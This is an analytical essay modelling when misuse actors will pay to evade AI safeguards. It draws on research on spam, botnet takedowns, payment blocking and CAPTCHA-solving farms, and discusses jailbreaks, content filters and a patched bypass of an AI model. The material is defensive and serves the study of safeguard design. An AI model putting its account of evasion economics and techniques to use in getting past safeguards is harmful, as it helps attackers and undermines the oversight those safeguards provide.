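# Predicting when misuse actors will invest in evading AI safeguards

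## What an attacker weighs before evading a safeguard

AI misuse means using an AI model to do harm, such as writing fraudulent messages, building malicious software, getting help with a weapon, or copying the model itself against its owner's terms. The companies that run the most capable models, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), rely on safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect misuse. Some people who run into a safeguard evade it, meaning they spend money or effort to get past it and keep using the same model. Others switch to a different model, tool or target, which criminologists call displacement, and the rest give up.

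A company adding a safeguard would like to know beforehand whether attackers will evade it or go elsewhere. The safeguard prevents little if they all evade it, and may only move the harm if they all go elsewhere. Spammers, sellers of fake accounts and advertising fraudsters faced the same choice years before language models existed, and researchers studying online crime worked out most of how to calculate whether evasion is worthwhile then.

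### Refusals, content filters and misuse monitoring

Developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for working malware. Attackers usually get around refusals with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model answer what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. An attacker who gets a refusal loses only a few seconds and the price of one request, but loses more once the company connects refusals to what it knows about the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained its GPT-6 Astra model so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A flagged attacker may keep the account but find it much less useful.

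A content filter is a separate classifier, usually a smaller AI system, that checks requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. An attacker therefore has to get past both the main model and the filter. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a blocked request often goes to a weaker model. For biology that model is Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that it cannot give a malicious user as much help. The attacker loses the better answer but can try again. Anthropic bills for certain blocked requests "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The charge applies to biology, to some work on building frontier AI models, and to distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Requests that the cybersecurity filter blocks before any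 output are free. Because honest users are charged too, Anthropic bills where its filters make the fewest mistakes. The charge for one blocked request is small, but it adds up for an attacker who needs thousands of attempts to find a gap.

AI companies monitor accounts and traffic for signs of misuse, then warn, suspend or ban the user. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes monitoring by automated classifiers and human reviewers. Companies may also demand proof of identity. Both Anthropic's *Identity verification* and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* mention government-issued ID, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that a ban can extend to the same person's other accounts and to new ones they try to open. How much an attacker loses if detected therefore depends on the account. Losing a throwaway account matters little, but losing one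 that required a real passport, or that a business depends on, matters a good deal. For a few offences, the attacker also risks prison. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports in six months to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 690,000 a year earlier (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). These figures count accounts, not people, and the 2026 page also lists breaches of the company's terms and of its rules on supported regions as grounds for enforcement, so the sixteenfold increase does not show a matching rise in deterrence. Some of the increase could come from attackers who open another account after each ban.

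### The decision as a sum

With gains and costs side by side, the choice comes down to a sum. An attacker does best to evade when

**N·s·g − F − N·c − q·L**

is greater than zero and also greater than A. The letters stand for the following.

- N: the number of uses before the defender closes the method, which is its bypass lifetime counted in uses
- s: the chance that each use works
- g: the payoff from a use that works
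- F: the fixed tooling cost, paid once to build or buy the method
- c: the tooling cost of each use, whether it works or not
- q: the chance of detection over the whole run
- L: what the attacker loses on detection
- A: the net gain from the best alternative

If A is positive and larger than the sum, the attacker switches. If neither is above zero, the attacker stops.

The parts of this comparison are old. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled crime as a gamble in which the offender weighs the gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of conviction. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, applied this approach to thieves who break into computers. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) models criminals who lock up a victim's files and demand payment. It has separate terms for the fixed cost of developing the software and the unit cost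 of attacking, which correspond to F and c here. In that model, a criminal who doesn't attack earns zero. The comparison here includes A because real attackers usually have something else they could do.

In a hypothetical case, an attacker is considering an evasion method that would last for 10,000 uses. Half of the uses would succeed, and each success is worth $1, so the method would bring in $5,000. It would cost $2,000 to build and ten cents per use to run, or $1,000 in total running costs. There is also a one in five chance of detection, which would destroy $1,000 worth of accounts, so the expected loss is $200. That leaves a profit of $1,800. The attacker would go ahead if there were no better option, but would switch to a less protected model if that would net $2,500.

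If the defender closes the method after 5,000 uses, income drops to $2,500 and running costs drop to $500, but the $2,000 and $200 costs don't change, so the attacker loses $200. The attacker needs 5,500 uses to break even and 11,750 to match the $2,500 alternative.

| Change to the example | Evasion nets |
|---|---|
| None | $1,800 |
| Method closed after 5,000 uses | −$200 |
| Success rate halved, to 0.25 | −$700 |
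| Cost per use doubled, to $0.20 | $800 |
| Chance of detection doubled, to 0.4 | $1,600 |
| Loss on detection raised tenfold, to $10,000 | $0 |

Halving the success rate hurts the attacker more than halving the lifetime, because the attacker still pays for the uses that fail. Doubling the chance of detection hardly matters as long as the attacker has so little to lose. Other numbers could change this ranking, but catching people more often usually does little if all they lose is a cheap account.

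The $2,000 counts against evasion only until the attacker spends it. An attacker who has already built the tool and learns that it will last just 5,000 uses can still clear $1,800 by using it, and will carry on if there is no better alternative. Carrying on leaves an overall loss of $200, while stopping would leave a loss of $2,000. To discourage the investment in the first place, a defender needs a reputation for closing methods quickly.

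### How long a method lasts

Schechter and Smith calculated the value of such speed. In their model, a thief uses one secret flaw to rob victim after victim, and each theft has some probability of exposing the flaw, which the defenders then repair. If that probability is one in a hundred, the thief can expect a hundred thefts. The flaw is worth the expected profit from one theft divided by the probability of exposure, so doubling that probability halves the value. The model assumes that defenders cannot get anyone convicted or block an attack nobody has seen before. The thief must still subtract the cost of finding the flaw, which is why halving the flaw's lifetime in the example above turned the profit into a loss.

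An attacker can respond to the threat of repair by moving faster. Schechter and Smith contrast the patient thief with one who automates the attack to hit as many targets as possible before a repair arrives. But many break-ins in a short time are harder to hide, and the automated thief can no longer adapt the attack to each victim.

The best-documented repair of an AI model's safeguards involves Anthropic's Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, describes a new content filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The model was offline for most of those three weeks because of American export controls. The episode is good evidence of how fast a company can act once it knows about a bypass. But a criminal who finds one has every reason to keep quiet, so the episode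 is not evidence of how long an unreported method survives. The new filter also flags more harmless coding requests, and a defender can flag only so many of those before paying customers leave.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why so few internet users had their accounts hijacked, even though users choose weak passwords, reuse them everywhere and ignore warnings. Estimates at the time put the share below 5 percent a year. If security is only as strong as its weakest link, nearly everybody should have been a victim.

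Their answer is that the weakest-link view fits an attacker who is fixed on one victim. Someone who attacks a million people at once cannot tell beforehand which of them have been careless, so the attacker pays to try them all and collects the average return. Many attacks that work well on the right victim lose money on average. Suppose that 1 percent of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, and that a script can discover the dog's name for 1 percent of customers and the bank username for 1 percent. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. If that account holds $100 and a hundred rivals are trying the same attack, the expected share is $1, which would not cover the cost of looking up a million dogs' names.

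The percentages are assumed, but the argument holds without exact values because several small chances multiply while the effort of trying does not shrink. Oddly, this means careless users escape attack because other users are careful, or careless in some other way.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) adds that an attacker who gains access still has to turn it into money. A thief with a bank password must move the money somewhere the bank cannot recover it. That requires a "money mule", who accepts the transfer and wires it on. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before the bank catches up, so the scarce resource is mules rather than passwords. An answer from an AI model is likewise only a step towards a payoff. A convincing scam letter earns nothing until somebody sends money, so g in the formula must be what remains after accounting for the success or failure of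 all the later steps.

Attackers' behavior is consistent with this. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) reports that, across most types of software, the top 10 percent of vulnerabilities accounted for 90 percent of attacks. This is not proof, since the pattern would look much the same if attackers simply disliked work.

The argument applies only partly to AI misuse. Many users of an AI model face the same filter, whereas potential fraud victims have different habits. An attacker who gets past the filter once has learned something about the next attempt, so the weakest link matters again. The argument still applies when a fraudster who has used the model has to find people who will pay, but the costs at that stage may be changing. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) starts from a similar calculation, profit per victim times the number of victims minus the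 cost of developing the attack. Tailoring an attack to each victim used to take expensive human labour, so attackers targeted whatever their victims had in common. A language model that does the tailoring for cents would make some of the attacks that were missing in 2011 worth trying. It would also make access to such a model more valuable, which would give attackers more reason to evade its safeguards.

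### What else the attacker could do

A profitable attack may never happen if an easier one pays just as much. Florêncio and Herley give the example of European chip-and-PIN cards. Security researchers found a way to make a shop terminal accept a card without the right PIN. But European shops also took American cards, which lacked that protection, so thieves had no reason to use the harder attack.

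This makes a defender's job easier than it looks, because the safeguard only has to make the attack worth less than the attacker's alternative. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) estimates that an attack had an expected value of roughly $47,000 to $171,000 at the payment rates of the time. If fewer victims paid, that value could fall to between about $22,000 and $43,000, which a would-be extortionist could earn as a software engineer in Europe. Eliminating the profit would require payment rates to fall much further, to between 2.5 and 4.6 percent. The comparison assumes that the extortionist can get the engineering job and would be content with it. In a country with few such jobs, the alternative is worth less, so the safeguard has to reduce the value of the attack further.

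An attacker's alternative to evading an AI model's safeguards is usually to use another model. When Anthropic examined the bypass that Amazon had reported, it found that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result because its product was under export controls. If this finding is right, anyone who invested effort in the bypass could have found the same flaws with another model.

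The company has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to rate jailbreaks on four criteria, which match the formula fairly well. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, which corresponds to the payoff compared with the alternative. Breadth is how many different tasks one technique unlocks, and so how much use an attacker gets from a single F. Ease of weaponization affects s and c, and discoverability affects F. The criteria leave out detection and bypass lifetime, so a jailbreak could rate as severe and still be a poor investment if the company would close it within days.

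### Where the formula strains

Attackers do not know these numbers, so they have to guess how long a method will last and how closely anyone is watching. Some buy a tool that stops working the next week, while others avoid a filter they could easily have evaded. Herley points out that attackers cannot directly observe even how profitable a target is. This matters less in an established trade, where attackers repeat and copy what makes money and drop what does not. The trade as a whole can end up close to the most profitable choices even though hardly anyone in it has calculated them. AI misuse is newer and its safeguards change from month to month, so there has been less time for this trial and error.

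The models also differ on punishment. Florêncio and Herley treat the risk of arrest on the internet as negligible and assume that only costs deter attackers, whereas Schechter and Smith include the chance of conviction for every theft. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the attacker's country and the offence, so q and L need to be estimated separately for each group.

Some attackers are not after money. Florêncio and Herley leave out revenge, curiosity and the wish for fame. Schechter and Smith note that terrorists gain from the damage itself and probably believe they have less to lose if caught. For such attackers, g can still be defined as the most they would give for a success, but it can't be looked up in a market, and a safeguard that only makes misuse unprofitable gives them no reason to stop.

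## Email spam: filters, botnet shutdowns and blocked payments

Spammers are a good first test of the formula because they work for money and researchers measured much of what they earned and paid. Most of the measurements date from 2008 to 2012. Defenders were already filtering spam by then. They next disconnected the computers that controlled it, and later closed the bank accounts that received the money.

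### How a spam email made money

Few spammers still owned the shops they advertised. As Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues explain in *Click Trajectories* (2011), an affiliate program ran the online shop, took the card payments and arranged delivery. Spammers were affiliates who brought in customers and were typically paid a commission of 30 to 50 percent of each sale.

To reach those customers, spammers needed a botnet, a network of computers hijacked with malicious software. They either ran their own or rented one. Some also sent email from free webmail accounts, with help from suppliers who solved CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out) or sold ready-made accounts. The link in the email needed a domain name and a web server, often from a "bulletproof" hosting company, which charges more and ignores complaints.

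In October 2010, Levchenko and colleagues made a purchase through a spam email advertising Viagra. A botnet called Grum had sent the email, which linked to a domain registered in Russia nine days before. A machine in China looked up the address, a machine in Brazil served the shop's pages and another in Turkey took the payment details. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later a packet arrived from Chennai in India. A defender could have broken this chain at any of these points, but some parts were much cheaper to replace than others.

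### One sale in twelve million emails

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a botnet called Storm to measure how often spam led to a sale. Storm's owners sent instructions to the spamming machines through other infected machines that acted as relays. The researchers ran eight relays of their own and changed the instructions that passed through them, so that the links in the emails led to copies of the advertised shop that the researchers controlled. Storm would have sent the emails anyway. The copies took no card details, and the researchers counted a sale when a visitor reached the purchase page.

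Researchers followed about 348 million pharmacy emails over 26 days. Mail servers accepted an estimated 83 million of them, which led to 10,522 visits to the shop and 28 attempted purchases. Those purchases would have totaled $2,731.88.

That is about $7.90 for every million emails, of which an affiliate on a 50 percent commission would have kept about $3.90. Renting a botnet cost a little under $80 per million emails, according to the anecdotal reports that the researchers used. A spammer who rented one would have paid more than $25,000 to send this campaign and earned less than $1,400. In the formula, s was one in 12.4 million and g was about $49, so the average email brought in a twentieth of its cost, c. Sending more emails would have increased the loss.

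Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that its owners were advertising for themselves, partly because the pharmacy emails went to the same addresses as the emails that spread Storm to new computers. An owner pays almost nothing per email, since the people whose computers Storm had hijacked were paying for the electricity and the internet connection. The main expense is the fixed cost of writing and maintaining the software, which the researchers guessed would take two or three good programmers. They had intercepted only about 1.5 percent of the botnet, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have brought in $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million a year if it never paused. About half of that would have gone to the affiliate program.

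Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other spam. By 2011 Levchenko and colleagues described renting as common, so other campaigns presumably earned more per email or paid less for delivery. But even a single measurement was better than the published guesses. Newspapers had quoted Joshua Corman of IBM as saying that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day". A defender who believed him would have thought Storm's owners could afford almost any countermeasure.

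### Filters and the spammers' cheap answers

Spam filters at the time worked well. Kanich and colleagues also had Storm send its pharmacy emails to test accounts. About one in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department, on a slightly lenient setting, let through one in 760.

Blacklists also identified sending computers quickly. Of the machines that sent delivery reports, 81 percent appeared on one widely used blacklist at some point. Most of these were on it before they received any work from Storm, and the blacklist added half of the rest within an hour and a half.

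Spammers had already found ways around both defences. To evade filters that recognised wording, they wrote software that composes a different message for every recipient. Storm's machines did this from templates and word lists, so changing the wording took almost no work once programmers had built the system. To get around blacklists, spammers stopped sending through other people's badly secured mail servers and moved to botnets, where a blocked machine is one among many thousands. When defenders began to blacklist web addresses, spammers used disposable domains that forwarded visitors to the real shop. Changing the format was easy too. In March 2010 the average spam message grew by 30 percent, which Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) attributes to a revival of image spam, probably because spammers could reuse the same image templates.

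Spammers also sent more messages, and one estimate put the total above 120 billion a day by 2008. A filter lowers s, but a sender whose c is close to zero can compensate by sending more messages (a larger N). A spammer who rents a botnet cannot do this so easily, because each message has to bring in enough money to cover its rental cost. Filters therefore probably hurt renters more than botnet owners.

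Kanich and colleagues also found many small email domains that seemed to have no effective spam protection and that together added up to a significant population. Response rates were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to better filtering and better-informed users, because the ratio of responses to pharmacy offers and to fake greeting cards was similar in most countries. Gmail's filter protected only Gmail's users, so a spammer who mailed everybody could still make a living from other recipients.

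### McColo and the botnets that came back

On November 11, 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in California, after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation into its customers. According to Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009), this cut off the servers controlling six major botnets. The infected machines lost contact with the servers and stopped sending spam.

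Google's *2008: The year in spam* (2009) puts the fall in spam volume at 70 percent. Spamhaus, which compiles blacklists, saw a fall of about 60 percent. Other reports ranged from 5 to 90 percent, and Spamhaus suspects that the low figures came from companies that counted spam only after a blacklist had removed most of it. Clayton's data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers fit that explanation, because email from blacklisted senders fell by more than spam as a whole. Email to nonexistent addresses fell from 900,000 a day to about 50,000. McColo's botnets had evidently sent a lot of spam that was easy to reject, so customers whose providers already rejected it would have noticed less improvement than the headline figures suggested.

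The infected machines were still infected, however. McColo got back online for a few hours through another provider, Telia, and they began sending again.

Telia soon withdrew, but spam volume was rising within two weeks. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) cites one estimate of less than half the old level and another of about two thirds. In late January Google reported that volume had risen 156 percent since November. If that was measured from the low point, volume was back to about three quarters of the old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports a full recovery by the second half of March. Martin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) says the recovery took four months, but it relies on Google's figures. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) used a security company's data and also found that volume had recovered. If the recovery was roughly steady,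 the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam.

Later shutdowns reduced spam for less time. Spam recovered in under a month after the hosting company 3FN went offline, and in two days after Real Host did. Google had seen signs that spammers were building sturdier botnets, or running them below capacity to avoid exposing another host. Spammers seem to have learned from earlier shutdowns, though 3FN and Real Host may simply have carried less spam than McColo.

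Defenders then targeted the botnets themselves. In late 2009 they crippled Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers, and in early 2010 they shut down or curtailed several others, including Waledac. Spam in the first quarter of 2010 was 12 percent lower than in the previous quarter but 6 percent higher than a year earlier. Google concluded that spammers who lose a botnet "simply buy, rent, or deploy another". Google was selling spam filtering to businesses and its posts advertise the service, but it was also measuring three billion email connections a day.

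Hijacked computers were cheap, which makes the recovery less surprising. Levchenko and colleagues quote about $200 per thousand for Western machines and $5 to $10 per thousand for Asian ones. At those prices, a spammer could have replaced all of Mega-D's 250,000 machines for between $1,250 and $50,000, not counting the control software. A shutdown destroys a botnet the spammer has already paid for, and the spammer will pay that fixed cost again if he expects the next botnet to last long enough to earn it back, which in this case did not take long.

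### Three banks behind 95 percent of the goods

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam and worked out which affiliate programs were behind the shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and software. They then tried to place 120 orders. A bank authorised 76 of them, and the researchers could identify the bank each time from the card records.

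Three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods that this spam advertised. One of them, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60 percent. The researchers assumed that a program used the same bank for all its shops, and their repeat purchases almost always confirmed this.

The banks were a good target because spammers depended on a few of them and found them harder to replace than domain registrars. A single Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the domains, but a spammer could move to another registrar within minutes.

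| What the spammer lost | Replacement around 2010 |
|---|---|
| Domain name | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Hijacked computers | $5 to $200 per thousand |
| Bulletproof web hosting | From $30 a month |
| Merchant bank account | At least five days and often weeks, plus setup fees and any money the old bank kept |

The money that the old bank kept could be the largest item. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that banks, which regard online pharmacies as risky customers, commonly hold back 10 percent of a seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller who loses the account can also lose that money, which in many cases came to more than $1 million. This loss is L in the formula, and for a spammer with a blacklisted computer it was a fraction of a dollar.

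Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for four more months and found that many programs had changed banks, but almost always within the same small group. Only one new bank appeared. The researchers proposed listing these banks and having American banks refuse to pay them for certain kinds of goods, as American banks already did for some online gambling. The list could grow faster than sellers could open accounts at new banks.

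### Who found another bank and who quit

Card networks and brand owners instead tried to cut off sellers' card payments. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeit goods, and raised fines for the banks that served them. From November 2011 brand owners made test purchases, identified the seller's bank and complained to the card network, which then pressed the bank to close the account. McCoy and colleagues had records of about 170 such complaints, and of their own purchases over more than two years from 25 pharmacy programs and 15 programs selling counterfeit software.

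Sellers abandon accounts for many reasons, so the researchers compared accounts that had drawn a complaint with those that had not. When an account fell out of use, they checked what happened to the next purchase from the same program.

| Next purchase | Pharmacy, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
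| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

The complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks. There is no sign in these figures that complaints drove pharmacies out of business, since purchases stopped slightly less often after a complaint than without one. The 38 percent for software is only six of sixteen accounts. Some sellers had also learned to recognise and refuse the researchers' orders, so a failed purchase does not always mean the shop has closed.

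The sellers' own messages make the software result more convincing. In late November 2011, a program called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum announced that the era of such software was ending, and a week later wrote that every program had closed. This was exaggerated, because some still took orders. But one large software company had complained about all the programs and pursued each new account they opened, so a bank had little reason to accept them. The pharmacy complaints were less thorough, and the pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable.

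McCoy and colleagues describe many ways the survivors evaded the complaints, several of them expensive. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers or demanded a scan of a driving licence to screen out undercover buyers. Honest customers hated this, and one affiliate complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Other programs stopped accepting new customers. Two programs that sold software kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could file a complaint about it. Pharmacies similarly sold generic sildenafil in place of Viagra, though customers might not recognise the name.

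Sellers also lied to the card networks about what they sold. In 2010, nearly 90 percent of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for medicines. By the last two months of the study, about 70 percent carried a false code, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Sellers could lose these accounts more easily, because a bank that discovered the deception could close them without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

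Payment blocking led to plenty of evasion, probably more inventive than anything spammers did to get past filters, but it also made evasion expensive enough to force some sellers out. An investigator could start the process of closing a seller's account with a purchase of a few tens of dollars, and the seller might lose weeks of trade and a large deposit. Unlike a filter, a closed account also stopped sales to every customer at once, however the advertisement had reached them.

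### What spammers earned and what spam cost

The spam trade as a whole was small. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide before expenses, so their profit was smaller. They estimate that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion, about a hundred times that revenue.

Rao and Reiley add that the cost would have been much higher without companies' spending on anti-spam technology, so filters were worth having even though spammers kept adapting to them. Spam revenue also limits how far that adaptation can go, because spammers and merchants cannot for long spend more on evasion than they earn. Damage is a poor guide to an attacker's budget, and somebody who judged spammers' resources by the $20 billion cost would have expected far more sophisticated evasion than $200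 million in revenue could buy.

### Did blocked payments push criminals into cryptocurrency?

Sellers who lost their merchant accounts at the time tried other forms of payment but mostly failed. Pharmacies offered Western Union and direct bank payments, and a few American ones offered cash on delivery. Software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success, according to McCoy and colleagues. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that one large online pharmacy got over 95 percent of its revenue through card networks. Customers have little reason to learn a new way to pay when another shop still takes cards. Closing a merchant account may still achieve little if the seller can move to a currency that no bank controls.

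At least some of the infrastructure used for spam was later used for ransomware, a more harmful crime whose victims, unlike a shop's customers, cannot go to another seller. CryptoLocker, a ransomware program that appeared in September 2013, locked people's files and typically demanded about $300, payable in Bitcoin or by other methods. The security company Dell SecureWorks found that criminals spread it partly through Cutwail, one of the botnets whose shop advertisements Levchenko and colleagues had collected in 2010.

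It is harder to say whether blocked payments caused the move. A $300 ransom was about six times the commission on one of Storm's sales, so botnet owners would have had a reason to switch even if Visa had done nothing. Bitcoin had also become easier to buy and sell by then. McCoy and colleagues tracked shops and their banks, not individual spammers, so their data can't show where the affiliates of the closed programs went. The objection is a good reason to doubt that harm fell as much as sales did, but it doesn't show that the blocking failed.

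### Sender rules, AI-written spam and targeted fraud

Email providers have since made it harder to forge a sender. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require bulk senders (at Gmail, those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day) to prove that an email comes from the domain it names. Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook in May 2025. Google reported 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users in 2024, but much of that drop probably came from legitimate companies correcting their settings. A spammer can still register a cheap domain and authenticate it, so the rules hinder impersonation of known companies more than they hinder spam in general.

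Anyone with a language model can now produce the varied wording that Storm's programmers had to build by hand. In June 2025 the email security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, estimated that AI had written 51 percent of the spam it detected that April. The estimate depends on a detector that may misclassify polished human writing as AI-written. The researchers found better grammar and a more formal tone but little change in tactics, so spammers seem to use AI mainly to send the same kinds of spam more cheaply.

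Targeted fraud involves larger sums. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to transfer money. The FBI received 21,442 complaints about it for 2024, with reported losses of $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint. That average is more than 2,600 times the commission on one of Storm's sales. The cost of writing the email hardly matters at that scale, which may be why Barracuda's study put AI's share of these messages at only 14 percent. Email authentication does not help when the criminal has broken into the supplier's real account. But the money still has to pass through a bank, and when the FBI asked banks to stop about 3,000 fraudulent transfers in 2024, they froze roughly two thirds of the money.

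## CAPTCHAs and phone checks: the price of a fake account

Google, Yahoo and Twitter offer free accounts because they earn money by showing ads to their users. This only works if there is a person behind the account, which CAPTCHAs are meant to check. Typically a site shows distorted letters or a grid of photographs, which most people can interpret and which programs, at least originally, could not. Sites put these tests in front of sign-up forms, comment boxes and ticket sales, so that somebody who wants ten thousand accounts has to pass a test for each one.

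Attackers want so many accounts because each one is short-lived. A spammer can send email from a free account only until the provider notices, and then needs another. Scammers on social networks have the same problem. An account at one company also helps to open accounts elsewhere, since many sites require only a working email address to sign up.

The cost of evading CAPTCHAs is unusually well documented because answers were sold by the thousand at published prices, and researchers could buy them too. Spammers, by contrast, had to build their own means of evasion from botnets, domains and hosting.

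### Buying and selling answers

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the trade as customers and as workers. Between September 2009 and February 2010, they sent a puzzle every five minutes to eight solving services. The puzzles came from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, a test that many other sites used. The customer's software uploads the image to the service, a hired worker types the answer, and the service sends it back.

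The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand answers. Half of the answers arrived within 14 seconds, soon enough for most websites to accept them. At seven of the eight services, 86 to 89 percent of the answers were correct, and customers did not have to pay for wrong ones. The researchers had no answer key, so they counted the most common answer to each puzzle as the right one. They checked about a thousand puzzles by hand and found this method wrong roughly 8 percent of the time, so the accuracy figures are approximate.

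To study the trade from the workers' side, the researchers signed up as workers at two sites, Kolotibablo and PixProfit. They did not want to solve puzzles for attackers themselves, so they submitted each one to the same service as a paying customer and typed in the answer it returned. Kolotibablo paid from 50 to just over 75 cents per thousand puzzles, and PixProfit paid $1. Krebs on Security (2012) later calculated that, at such rates, someone who solves six puzzles a minute for eight hours completes 2,880 and earns between about $1 and $2.88.

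Pay had been much better a few years before, judging by the job advertisements that Motoyama and colleagues found.

| Date | Typical pay per 1,000 CAPTCHAs |
|---|---|
| 2007 | As much as $10 |
| Mid-2008 | $1.50 |
| Mid-2009 | $1 |
| Mid-2010 | $0.75, and for some workers $0.50 |

Solving CAPTCHAs takes no training, so employers could hire wherever labour was cheapest. They first advertised for workers in Eastern Europe, then moved on to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The researchers confirmed part of this by submitting images that contained a request, in one of 14 languages, to enter the current time. Most workers just retyped the request, but 78 percent of the 1,583 who gave a recognisable time were in China's time zone.

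The services also undercut one another. One told its workers it was losing business to cheaper rivals, and soon cut their pay from $1 to 75 cents. Two of the eight services closed during the study, probably because of this competition. But the owner of a mid-priced service, whom the researchers call Mr. E, told them that half his revenue was profit.

### Why hired people beat software

Websites kept changing their CAPTCHAs, so a program that read them did not end up cheaper than the worst-paid workers, even though it cost almost nothing to run.

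An October 2008 version of Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on internet forums, could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several major forum packages. The makers of those packages changed their puzzles, and by 2010 Xrumer could solve the standard puzzle of only one. Its author had connected it to two services that used human workers to solve CAPTCHAs in August 2009, presumably because constantly repairing the solver was no longer worth the effort.

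Software did worse on the largest sites' puzzles. A reCAPTCHA solver became public in December 2009. Motoyama and colleagues found that it solved 30 percent of the puzzles from early 2008 and 18 percent of those in use when the solver came out, while hired people solved 75 to 90 percent. By late January 2010 reCAPTCHA had changed again, and nobody updated the solver.

CAPTCHAs give the defender the easier job, which in most computer security contests belongs to the attacker. A spammer writes a new message and the defender has to recognise it as spam, whereas with a CAPTCHA the website creates a new puzzle and the attacker has to recognise what is in it. Inaccurate solvers were also easier to detect. Many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven wrong answers, and a sudden fall in the share of correct answers across a site strongly suggested that someone was using software. A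 low success rate (s) therefore also shortened the bypass lifetime (N).

The researchers compared hired labour with software, using a hypothetical $10,000 solver that gets 30 percent of puzzles right. Hired labour cost 50 cents per thousand answers, so the solver would become cheaper only after 20 million correct answers, or more than 65 million attempts. They put the whole industry's capacity at around a million puzzles a day. If reCAPTCHA took 40 days to change its puzzle, the longest it took in the winter of 2009, a single service would have needed 500,000 correct answers a day, about half of the industry's capacity, to recover the $10,000. Mr. E had tried software and called it "a big waste of time."

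Human solvers can adapt to a new kind of CAPTCHA without new software. In December 2009 Microsoft put a very different test on one of its sites, which asked visitors to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Within six weeks a service called DeCaptcher offered to solve it for $4 per thousand, twice its normal price. Its workers got 47 percent of these puzzles right and took 39 seconds on each, which was less accurate and slower than usual, but the service did not have to spend $10,000 on development.

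So the solving services let attackers pay a small amount per answer instead of a fixed cost that came back with every redesign. Anyone could start by buying a thousand answers for a dollar or two. Closing each bypass quickly no longer discouraged attackers much, because the services' customers had invested almost nothing and could wait if a redesign made the answers worse for a month.

### What the farms were attacking in 2023

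Websites have mostly stopped using CAPTCHAs with distorted letters. Starting in 2013, Google and others introduced tests that also track a visitor's behavior, such as mouse movements, and may show no puzzle if nothing looks suspicious. The website receives a token from the testing company and uses it to look up the result. In 2023, such tests made up 88 percent of the CAPTCHAs on leading websites.

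The solving services, which researchers now call CAPTCHA farms, changed as CAPTCHAs did. The worker's computer simulates a visit to the protected site, passes the test and sends the token to the customer, who uses it on the real site. Customers can also make the worker's connection appear to come from their own internet address and browser.

Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues noticed in *C-FRAME* that a CAPTCHA-solving farm now has to tell its workers which site it is attacking, because each CAPTCHA is tied to its site. They set up four fake workers at two farms, 2captcha and 9kw. Their software recorded each job and then altered it to stop the CAPTCHA from loading, so they neither solved any CAPTCHAs nor paid the farms. In 92 days between March and August 2023, they recorded 425,257 requests against 1,417 sites.

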